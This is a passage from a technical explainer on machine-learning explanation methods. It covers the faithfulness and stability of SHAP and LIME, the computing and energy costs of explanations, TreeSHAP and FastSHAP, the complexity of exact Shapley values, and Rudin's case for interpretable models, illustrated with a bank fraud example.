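√[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ],

where R measures how closely the attributions move with the model's output, and F measures faithfulness by masking features and seeing how far the output changes. Zero is best and 100% is worst. For SHAP and LIME, the scores ranged from 21.8% to 26.8% on the ordinary test data and from 38.2% to 43.6% with the planted feature, a rise of 14 to 18 points depending on the model and method. On images and text the scores started higher, and the rise ranged from half a point to 16 points.

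The explanations clearly got worse, but "inversion" may not be the right name for the problem. For SHAP on the random forest, F fell from 67.3% to 47.3% while R rose only from 8.7% to 11.4%, so nearly all of the increase in inversion comes from lost faithfulness. Penalising R is also questionable, because the attribution of a feature that really drives the output should change with the output. And a trained model seldom ignores a useless feature completely, so the planted feature may have deserved some of its weight. The attributions still mostly identified the right features, although their similarity to the true importances fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

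Tan and colleagues also propose a remedy, which shrinks any attribution that shifts when a feature changes slightly but the prediction doesn't. It reduced the rise in the inversion score by about 1.8 points on average, so most of the planted feature's effect remained.

### Stability

Kernel SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so running either one twice on the same payment can give two different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a German credit dataset. In one run, SHAP attributed a loan refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, with the same model and applicant, the top three factors were savings, the checking account and credit history. The model made its prediction with high confidence both times. If the lender had to send the applicant its principal reasons,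 the reasons listed would have depended on the random sample.

Hwang and colleagues separated this variation from that caused by retraining the model. Retraining generally mattered more on small datasets, and the explainer's sampling mattered more on large ones. Replacing the random background data with a fixed number of cluster averages made SHAP more repeatable, but its explanations could then differ sharply from those computed with the full background, so repeatability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP, although the two methods had different computing budgets. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP on a logistic regression, by contrast, gives the same answer every time, so any change in the explanation must come from a change in the model.

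In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) measured how stable SHAP explanations are when a model is retrained. Their models use 47 features to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air rather than by truck or ship. They trained six models on each of 100 random splits of 5,964 shipments and computed SHAP explanations for the first 20 splits, giving 190 pairs of runs to compare per model.

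The overlap score for two top-five lists is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share three of their five features score 3/7, or 0.43.

| Model | Accuracy | Overlap of top-five features between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 86.7% | 0.80 |
| Least stable neural network | at most 85.0% | 0.38 |

Gradient boosting, like a random forest, combines many trees. For most of the models, accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one point between runs, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed how much the reasons varied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the shipments being explained also changed from run to run.

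The most important features still differed between models after Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's feature importances over the 20 runs. The mean overlap between two models was 0.44, and the lowest was 0.11, which is one shared feature out of five. The models' accuracies were within four points of each other.

Such a disagreement could mean that the explanations are wrong or that the models really work differently. Balfaqih and Arief tested this by replacing each model's top five features with their average values. The predicted probabilities moved by an average of 18.3 points for SHAP's top five and 16.3 for LIME's, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The researchers conclude that the methods find features the models use, and that the models really work differently. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more caution because most of the 47 features barely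 matter, so an explanation could beat a random choice even if its top five were partly wrong.

One shipment of test kits to Nigeria shows how easily two correct explanations could mislead a reader. For most of the models, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive contribution towards air freight, while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. The signs can differ because SHAP compares this quantity with the quantities in other shipments, whereas LIME estimates how the prediction would change if this quantity rose a little.

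### Do more accurate models have better explanations?

In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues report that accuracy and explanation quality rise together, which looks like the opposite of a trade-off. They trained seven image networks on two datasets, one of birds and one of kahikatea, a New Zealand tree, and explained them with four methods. They scored each explanation by how much it overlapped the part of the image that a person had marked as the bird or the tree. Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and this score was between 0.52 and 0.79, depending on the dataset and the method. Both also tended to rise as each network trained.

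With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and one of the eight does. On the birds, the result depends heavily on AlexNet, an old network that was right only 49.5% of the time. Without it, the four correlations fall to between about −0.5 and 0.15. Inception-V3, the most accurate network on the birds, had worse explanations than ResNet-50 under all four methods. On the trees, the best network classified just six more test images correctly than the worst.

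The score doesn't measure faithfulness either. If a network recognises kahikatea trees by the swampy ground around them, a faithful explanation will highlight the ground and score badly. A rising score may mean that better networks rely more on the tree, with no improvement in the explanation method. An explanation can also be faithful to a model that fits the data poorly. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) describes fitted formulas in plain language. One set of formulas explained as little as 12% of the variance in the data, yet 90% of the runs produced an accurate description of the formula.

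*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence for the opposite. The study used 30,000 small image networks trained with different settings to test whether changes of settings that altered the predictions also altered the explanations. For two of four explanation methods, including integrated gradients, the match improved as accuracy rose. But when the researchers isolated the part of the effect that passed through the prediction, all four methods fell further short of the study's ideal in the more accurate networks. That ideal is an explanation that simply copies the prediction. It is a debatable standard, because two accurate networks can both classify a photo as a dog for different reasons, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The networks also had only about 5,000 parameters each. Together, the two studies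 don't establish whether explanations become more or less faithful as models improve.

### When predictions do change

Predictions change if developers act on an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of the test posts. LIME, an explanation method, showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. A version trained without many such features scored 88.6% on the same test. On web pages collected separately, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. The test posts had the same headers as the training posts, so relying on header words raised the original's score on that test.

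In a second experiment, people with no training in machine learning read LIME's explanations and struck out words that seemed irrelevant. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of three rounds. A round took each person 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the new web pages rose. The gain came from the retraining, which LIME's explanations guided.

Developers can also use explanations to choose between models. Jia and colleagues saved 50 versions of each network during training and picked one by its accuracy on a small validation set, its explanation score, or a mixture of the two. When the two counted equally, test accuracy was between 0.3 points lower and 0.9 points higher than when they picked by validation accuracy alone, depending on the network.

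Developers sometimes change a model's inputs to make its explanations easier to read. *Improving Explanations* replaced some of a model's features with ones that people had rated as more understandable, retrained the model, and explained it with SHAP. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, fell in three of four comparisons and rose slightly in the fourth. The largest drop was from 74.56% to 73.08%. The paper used a single data split, so differences this small could be due to chance. Changing the inputs can alter predictions even without retraining. When Patel grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bands before passing them to the frozen forest, between 0.8% and 5.8% of the 120 people he examined got a different prediction, and AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst.

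Changing the threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the analysts see that payments scoring between 0.80 and 0.85 nearly always score that high because of the merchant's country, which they consider a poor reason, and the bank raises its threshold to 0.85. The scores and the AUC stay the same, but the bank holds fewer payments. Recall will fall if any of the released payments were fraudulent, and precision may rise or fall. SHAP prompted the change, but the new threshold would give the same figures if the bank stopped computing explanations.

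## The computing time and energy that explanations need

Explaining the 120 held payments doesn't change model A, but it may take far more computing than the predictions did. LIME and Kernel SHAP both explain a model's predictions by running it on altered inputs. The computing time they need is therefore roughly the number of runs, or model evaluations, multiplied by the time each one takes.

### Counting model evaluations

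The Shapley formula compares the model's output with and without a feature, for every set of the other features. A model with M features has 2^M sets, because each feature is either known or unknown. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets, and every extra feature doubles the number. Each set needs one model evaluation for every record in the background data. With 25 background records, exact Shapley values for one payment would take about 26 million evaluations.

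Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the sets. If the bank samples 400, one explanation takes 400 × 25 = 10,000 evaluations. Explaining 120 payments takes 1.2 million evaluations, compared with 1,000 for scoring all 1,000 test payments. The explanations take two minutes if each evaluation takes a tenth of a millisecond, as it might for a small model, and almost 17 hours if each takes 50 milliseconds. Hardware that processes many inputs at once can shorten this time a lot, though the number of evaluations stays the same.

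Sampling produces only an estimate of the explanation. The estimate's random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sampled sets, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. The bank could instead save time by using fewer background records, but this may call for caution, because Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data sometimes changed the explanations sharply.

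By default, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. Grad-CAM needs only one pass through the network and one gradient calculation, so it should be far faster.

### Running times

The time an explanation takes depends on the method. In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024), Grad-CAM took 0.29 seconds per mammogram and LIME took 50.5 seconds. Explaining a prediction can also take much longer than making it. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) timed a network that classifies time series. A prediction took 7.5 milliseconds and a SHAP explanation of it took 6.2 seconds, about 830 times as long. Versions of the network that produce an explanation with each prediction were at most 7.5% slower at predicting.

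Neither SHAP nor LIME is always faster. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of explanation methods in business research, reports about 30 seconds per SHAP explanation and 0.1 seconds per LIME explanation. But *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) found LIME considerably slower than a version of SHAP designed for tree-based models, and the gap widened as the data grew.

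In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) found LIME faster than SHAP on one model and slower on another. For a random forest that imitates Amazon's product rankings, 283 explanations took 295 seconds with SHAP and 22 with LIME. For a neural network that predicts income, 36,177 explanations took 1,669 seconds with SHAP and 7,396 with LIME. However, the researchers extrapolated the last figure. The software made only 1,000 altered copies per explanation, and they multiplied its running time by five to match LIME's default of 5,000. The actual LIME run took about 1,479 seconds, slightly less than SHAP. Since the number of altered copies can change which method looks faster, a claim about speed should state it.

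### TreeSHAP

If the bank's model consists of decision trees, the software can read the trees instead of querying the model thousands of times. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced a method for this, now usually called TreeSHAP, in *Explainable AI for Trees*. It runs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than doubling with each added feature.

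Suppose one tree first splits payments by whether the phone is new. If it isn't, the score is 0.1. If it is, the score depends on the amount: 0.9 if it is over €500 and 0.4 otherwise. In the training data, 20% of payments came from new phones, and half of those were over €500. The analyst wants an explanation for a payment of €800 from a new phone, which scores 0.9.

The algorithm walks down the tree to find the output for a set of known features. At a question about a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the payment's value. At a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training payments that took it.

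| Known features | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) | 0.21 |
| Phone | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Amount | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Averaging over the two orders in which the phone and the amount can be revealed gives the phone 0.54 and the amount 0.15, which add up to the difference between 0.21 and 0.90. The payment's other features don't appear in this tree, so they get exactly zero without any calculation.

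The slow way to do this for a whole model is to repeat the walk for every set of features, which takes O(TLM2^M) time in the worst case. Here T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves (end points) in any tree, and M is the number of features. The O means that the time grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

TreeSHAP takes O(TLD²), where D is the depth of the deepest tree, meaning the most questions between the top and a leaf. It sends all the sets down the tree together. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a set reaches it, and there are at most D of them. The Shapley weight of a set also depends only on how many features it contains, so the algorithm can keep one running total for each size of set instead of tracking every set. Each leaf takes about D² steps, because the algorithm updates up to D or so totals at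 each of up to D questions. It repeats this for every leaf of every tree and can add up the results because the model's output is a sum over trees.

For a model with 20 features and 1,000 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, computing SHAP values by going through every subset of features takes about 1.3 trillion steps, while TreeSHAP takes about 2.3 million. TreeSHAP would take the same number of steps with 40 features.

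Lundberg and colleagues estimated how long sampling would have taken on a kidney-disease dataset with 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features. Estimates with little random error would have taken almost two days of processor time. Interaction values, which also give a number to each pair of features, would have taken over three years. TreeSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster on models of moderate size, and it gives the same answer on every run because it doesn't sample.

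### Which Shapley values are hard to compute

The tree above outputs 0.26 when only the amount is known, but that figure depends on how the unknown phone value is filled in. Suppose that half of all payments over €500 come from new phones, compared with 20% of payments overall. Researchers use at least three definitions of the output when an input is unknown, and these give different results for this payment.

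| Definition | Where the missing phone comes from | Output when only the amount is known |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Other payments over €500 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50 |
| Interventional | All payments | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 |
| Baseline | One fixed reference payment, from an old phone | 0.10 |

The choice also affects the computing time, sometimes enormously.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) studied the conditional definition. They first considered independent features, for which the conditional and interventional definitions agree, and proved that computing a model's SHAP values is then as hard as computing its average output, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work.

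Half of the proof is short. The SHAP values sum to the model's output minus its average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. The other half shows how to get SHAP values from averages. Because the Shapley weight depends only on the size of a set, it is enough to know vₖ, the total output over all sets of k known features. Take n yes-or-no features, each "yes" in the payment under study, and raise every feature's probability of "yes" from p to (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z. If E(z) is the model's average output under the new probabilities, then

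v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ E(z).

Computing E(z) for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which are enough to solve for all the totals. For 20 features, that means computing 21 averages per function instead of going through a million sets.

The averages are easy to compute for linear regression, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They are also easy for a decision tree, because the computer can add up the leaves' predictions, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. Logistic regression adds up its features in the same way as linear regression but then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and applying the curve to the average sum doesn't give the average probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks that use the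 same curve. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for that.

This result is odd for a model that people regard as easy to read, but it applies only to explanations of the probability. If the bank instead explains the sum before the curve, called the log-odds, it is explaining a linear regression, so the difficulty disappears. The analyst would then have to read contributions in log-odds, which are less familiar than probabilities.

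The assumption of independence matters more. Real features are related, as phones and amounts are in the example. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that conditional SHAP values are hard to compute even for trivial classifiers when the features follow a naive Bayes model, in which they are independent only within each class. The values are also #P-hard to compute when the probabilities are the frequencies in a dataset. So TreeSHAP can't be changed to compute exact conditional values for every tree in polynomial time, unless all #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. TreeSHAP's values are exact for its own way of walking the tree, which gives 0.26 in the example, but the conditional definition gives 0.50.

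In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues extended the analysis to the interventional and baseline definitions. They modeled related features with a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unseen states generates the features one after another. This model can also represent independent features and the frequencies in any finite dataset.

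| Model | Independent features | Related features, interventional | Related features, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Decision tree, or trees whose scores add up | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid (S-shaped) units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" here covers several formal classes of problems, none of which can be solved in polynomial time under standard assumptions. When features are related, the baseline definition gives the same pattern as the interventional one.

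A bank analyst can feasibly compute exact interventional values for a random forest's score, such as 0.87, when that score is the sum of the trees' scores. Exact values are hard to compute for a majority verdict, where each tree votes to hold or release a payment, even if the trees are the same.

These are worst-case results, so exact values may still be quick to calculate for a particular small network, and estimates can still be useful. But Marzouk and colleagues point out that methods such as Kernel SHAP come with no formal guarantee about the explanations they produce, so a user of a large network has no practical way to check an estimate against the exact values.

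### Training an explainer once

Kernel SHAP computes each payment's explanation from scratch, even if it has just explained a thousand similar payments. The bank could instead train a second network, called an explainer, that takes in a payment and immediately outputs each feature's contribution. Training the explainer on many payments with their true Shapley values would require the bank to do the computation it wants to avoid.

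Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way around this. Shapley values are also the solution to a least-squares problem. They are the contributions that best predict the model's output for each set of known features, given certain weights on the sets and the requirement that the contributions add up correctly. FastSHAP trains the explainer on that problem directly:

1. Pick a random training case, a random class and a random set S of features.
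2. Have the explainer output a contribution φᵢ for every feature i.
3. Spread any shortfall or excess in the total equally over the features, so that they sum correctly.
4. Compute the error (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)², where the sum runs over the features in S and v(∅) is the output when no feature is known.
5. Adjust the explainer's parameters to reduce this error, and repeat.

A flexible enough explainer, trained optimally on enough data, gives exact Shapley values. FastSHAP usually gets v(S) from another network, trained to imitate the model's output when some features are missing. One evaluation of that network replaces the average over background records.

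A trained explainer only approximates the true values, but it did so closely in these tests. On datasets about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy that FastSHAP reached with a single pass through its explainer.

Training takes time, so the explainer pays for itself only after enough explanations. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, published running times for three medical tasks on one processor core and one graphics card. The tasks were detecting a heart-conduction fault from electrocardiograms (ECGs), grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission to hospital from discharge notes. Their figures give the break-even point as

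FastSHAP's training time / (SHAP's time per explanation − FastSHAP's time per explanation).

| | ECG | Retina | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, seconds per explanation | 4.0 | 153 | 26 |
| FastSHAP, training time in minutes | 55 | 3,597 | 2,039 |
| Explanations needed to break even | 827 | 1,408 | 4,651 |
| Explanations in the experiment | 2,163 | 2,500 | 3,063 |

FastSHAP took less time than SHAP on the ECGs and the retinal images. On the notes it took longer, 2,039 minutes in total compared with 1,343 for SHAP, because the experiment ended before FastSHAP's faster explanations had made up for the time spent training it.

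These break-even points are rough. It is unclear from the published table whether FastSHAP's training time includes the network that handles missing features. If it doesn't, the three figures rise to about 1,080, 1,925 and 4,739. The break-even points also depend on how many sets SHAP samples, which the researchers chose for each task from a range of 512 to 8,192. With half as many sets, SHAP would take about half as long, and FastSHAP would need about twice as many explanations to break even.

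The calculation also assumes that the two methods' explanations are equally good, but FastSHAP's scored worse on two of the tasks. Jethani and colleagues tested each explanation by keeping only the features it rated highest and measuring how well a separate model could predict the diagnosis or outcome from them. They averaged the results over different numbers of features, with higher scores being better. When each method explained the predicted class, FastSHAP scored −1.851 on the retinas and SHAP −1.598, so the time saved on the retinas came with worse explanations, at least by this measure. On the notes, FastSHAP scored −0.627 and SHAP −0.615. The 95% intervals didn't overlap on either task. On the ECGs, FastSHAP did slightly better, but the intervals overlapped.

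An explainer approximates the Shapley values of one version of the model, so if the bank retrains the model every month, it has to retrain the explainer too. The explainer would then have to reach its break-even point within the month. Based on the ECG figures, the bank would need to hold at least 827 payments a month, or 4,651 based on the figures for the notes.

### Querying the model less

Two recent methods reduce computation in other ways. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) keeps LIME's approach of fitting a linear model around one case but chooses the altered copies more carefully. LIME draws its copies at random, and many are so far from the original case that they get almost no weight, but the model still has to evaluate them.

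How much computation this wastes depends on the width of the neighbourhood. LIME gives a copy at distance d from the original the weight exp(−d²/2κ²), where κ sets the width and defaults to ¾√m for m features. If the copies are scattered around the original with the same spread as the training data, d² averages m, and a copy at that distance gets a weight of exp(−8/9), or about 0.41. At the default width, most copies therefore still affect the explanation. But a strongly curved model needs a narrower neighbourhood, because a straight line fits it only over a short distance. At κ = ¼√m, the same copy would get a weight of 0.0003, and nearly all the evaluations would be useless.

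Stadler and colleagues replace the random draw with D-optimal design, a statistical technique for planning experiments. It picks the points where measurements would most narrow down the linear model's coefficients as a group. A linear model of 40 features has 41 coefficients, so if the black box were perfectly linear near the payment, 41 well-chosen evaluations would determine them all, compared with LIME's 5,000. Real models aren't perfectly linear, so more points are necessary. Stadler and colleagues report a significant reduction in evaluations, but their work covers only models that predict a number from tabular data.

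Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, makes no extra queries at all. It takes predictions that the model has already made and fits one simple model to all of them:

prediction ≈ F(G + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …).

Here G is a constant, each fⱼ is a learned function of feature j alone, and F is the S-shaped curve for a classifier. During fitting, the software randomly drops features so that the sum gives a reasonable guess from those that remain. Feature j's contribution to a prediction is then fⱼ(xⱼ), which the computer can look up almost instantly.

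The largest test used a version of the language model RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to predict the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. Rawal and colleagues explained the model's predictions for 101 cases on a laptop without using its graphics processor. The first Rule of Thumb explanation took 1,160 seconds, nearly all of it for fitting, and each later one took under 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation.

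From these figures they calculate that Rule of Thumb can produce 13 million additional explanations in the time SHAP takes for one. That comparison leaves out fitting time. For the 101 cases actually explained, SHAP took about 37 hours and Rule of Thumb about 19 minutes, making Rule of Thumb roughly 115 times faster. It can save time even when few explanations are needed, since SHAP's seven fastest explanations together took as long as all 101 from Rule of Thumb. The saving is smaller on small tabular problems. For 154 explanations of a diabetes model, Rule of Thumb took 1.0 second and LIME took 1.4 seconds.

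Rule of Thumb gets much of its speed from measuring something different from what SHAP and LIME measure. SHAP and LIME estimate how the model would respond if this payment were different. Rule of Thumb measures how much a feature's value helps, on average across the dataset, in guessing the model's output. With tabular data, an amount of €800 therefore gets the same contribution in every payment. In the small tree above, the amount makes no difference when the phone is old, but Rule of Thumb would give it the same importance as when the phone is new.

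Rawal and colleagues compared the passages each method highlighted in the court cases with those that law students had marked as important. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62, where guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers note that this measures agreement with the students, not necessarily the quality of the explanation. It is a test of plausibility, as defined earlier, so it doesn't establish that the faster explanations are as faithful to RoBERTa as SHAP's.

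The saving matters more when someone else runs the model. A bank that pays a provider for each call to a language model would pay for about 500 extra calls per explanation with SHAP's default settings and 5,000 with LIME's. It would pay for no extra calls with Rule of Thumb if it had kept enough past predictions.

### Energy

Energy is power multiplied by time, so running times give a first estimate of energy use. The graphics card in the medical experiments, an AMD MI50, has a maximum rated power of 300 watts. For this estimate, we assume it drew that much throughout the work on the 2,500 retina images.

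| Method | Hours | Energy of the graphics card at full power |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 106 | 32 kWh |
| FastSHAP, including training | 60 | 18 kWh |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0.16 kWh |

For SHAP that comes to about 13 watt-hours per image, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in an hour and a quarter. The card probably uses less, since cards seldom run at full power all the time, but the processor and cooling would add to the total.

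Energy use depends on power as well as running time, so a faster method may not save energy in proportion. A graphics card may finish a job in a tenth of the time a laptop processor takes but draw several times the power. Rawal and colleagues expect their gains in speed to directly reduce environmental impact, and Stadler and colleagues call their method green because it needs fewer evaluations. Both inferences are reasonable when the hardware stays the same, but comparing methods across different machines requires measuring power.

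Stadler and colleagues also point out that even a small amount of computation per explanation can matter, because developers usually train a model once or occasionally but run it for every prediction. If a law or a company policy required a LIME explanation with each prediction, the model would run 5,001 times per prediction instead of once. By the same arithmetic, the bank's 120 Kernel SHAP explanations account for more than 99.9% of the model evaluations in its test, though the bank explains only 12% of the payments.

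## Replacing a complex model with an interpretable one

The bank could avoid this computation by replacing model A with a model that the analyst can read. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful and takes almost no extra time to produce. But the new model will hold different payments, and it may catch less fraud.

### Approximation error and estimation error

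Because the bank has only a finite sample to learn from, the model it finds is usually worse than the best one in the set it searches, whether that set is F (everything a large network can represent) or G (the small trees). Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) built a theory on this gap in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assume only that somebody can judge whether each model in F is interpretable for the task and the audience, and they leave "interpretable" undefined because researchers disagree about what it means. The models that pass form the subset G, and requiring interpretability means searching G instead of F.

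If a search over F returns the model f, the error rate of f on new cases is

R(f) = R*(F) + [R(f) − R*(F)],

where R*(F) is the lowest error rate of any model in F. The term R*(F) is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra error that comes from choosing with limited data.

Restricting the search to G can't reduce the approximation error, because every model in G is also in F. It usually reduces the estimation error, which depends on how flexible the set of models is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in a set can label in every possible way. If it is 1,000, there are 1,000 payments that some model in the set would fit perfectly even if the bank had labeled them by tossing a coin. For a search that picks the model with the fewest training errors, the estimation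 error is very likely to stay below a ceiling of roughly

constant × √(V/m),

where V is the VC dimension and m is the number of training cases. G can't have a larger VC dimension than F, so its ceiling is no higher. The actual estimation error can be anywhere below the ceiling, so a particular search over G may still turn out worse.

Suppose the full set of models, F, has an approximation error of 0.08 and an estimation error of 0.06, while the interpretable subset, G, has errors of 0.10 and 0.02. The bank's error rate is then 0.14 if it chooses from F and 0.12 if it chooses from G. Requiring an interpretable model makes the bank's predictions more accurate here, even though F contains a better model than any in G.

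The result changes if the bank collects more data. Suppose the errors above came from 10,000 training payments, and the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of payments, as the ceiling does.

| Training payments | Full set | Interpretable subset |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| 40,000 | 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| 160,000 | 0.08 + 0.015 = 0.095 | 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 |

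With 160,000 payments, the restriction lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and with unlimited data it would lower it by two. A small lender and a large bank could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of fraud. The large bank's network may overtake the interpretable model with even fewer payments if F contains a nearly perfect model, because the estimation error can then shrink as 1/m instead of 1/√m.

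All this assumes that the computer can find the best-fitting model, which may be harder in the smaller set. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic. Suppose the bank wants a rule that holds a payment if every condition on list 1 is true, or every condition on list 2, or every condition on list 3. An analyst could read such a rule, but if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn rules of this form in general.

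The same rule has another form that a computer can learn quickly. With two lists, "(new phone and foreign merchant) or (large amount and night)" is equivalent to

(phone or amount) and (phone or night) and (merchant or amount) and (merchant or night).

With three lists, each bracket contains three conditions. Each feature can appear as itself or as its opposite, so 40 yes-or-no features give (2 × 40)³ = 512,000 possible brackets. If some rule of this kind fits the data perfectly, a computer can work out in polynomial time which brackets to keep, though it may need more training data and may keep thousands of brackets. The short rule would make no more errors than the long one, but the bank has no practical way to find it.

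The theory simplifies what people do. It treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property and requires that judgment to be independent of the training data, whereas analysts usually look at a trained tree before deciding that they can read it. The bank also can't use the theory to calculate the two errors for its own case. The theory shows that a readable model can be better, worse or equally good, but not how often each happens.

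### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that when data is structured and sensibly prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models (deep networks, random forests) and much simpler, readable ones (logistic regression, short lists of rules). Structured data here means tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as an amount or an age. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and accepts that some applications may need a black box, but hasn't come across one in high-stakes work.

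One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar true and false positive rates. The short model is also harder to misapply because it has fewer inputs. If clerks enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one mistake.

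COMPAS, though, is a black box because it is secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts don't need COMPAS, but not how an interpretable model performs against a complex one. Rudin also cites more relevant work, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

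A 2018 competition provides a better test. The credit-score company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize.

Rudin also argues that readable models help people improve their data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and processing it again. Readable models aren't the only way to find such faults, though. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier they had already trained and found that it relied on message headers.

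Building an accurate readable model takes more effort. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, CORELS includes a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin accepts that many organizations lack people who can do such work, but thinks the extra time costs less than a flawed model in high-stakes decisions.

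### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for why accurate readable models might be common is the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes, and Breiman first applied it to models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

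{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ },

where L is the average loss on the training data and θ is a tolerance. If the bank's best model has a training error of 5% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 6% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of all the models in F.

Many models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set of these models, called the Rashomon set, may be large. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one interpretable model.

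Semenova and colleagues make this precise with two theorems. The first assumes that the simple models are drawn at random from all the models. If 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, the chance that none of 500 simple models is in it is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. They call this setup artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. The second assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models.

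Much depends on the assumption that some simple model makes nearly the same predictions as an accurate one. A small decision tree divides the cases into a few groups and gives everyone in a group the same score. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about approximating a smooth function of d features by N constant pieces, in which the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that bound takes four times as many pieces with two features, and 2⁴⁰ times as many, or about a trillion, with forty. A tree that checks at most six conditions for each payment has at most 64 groups. That may be plenty if fraud depends on only a few features. But the bank can't infer whether it does from the size of the Rashomon set, because even an enormous set could consist entirely of models that combine forty features.

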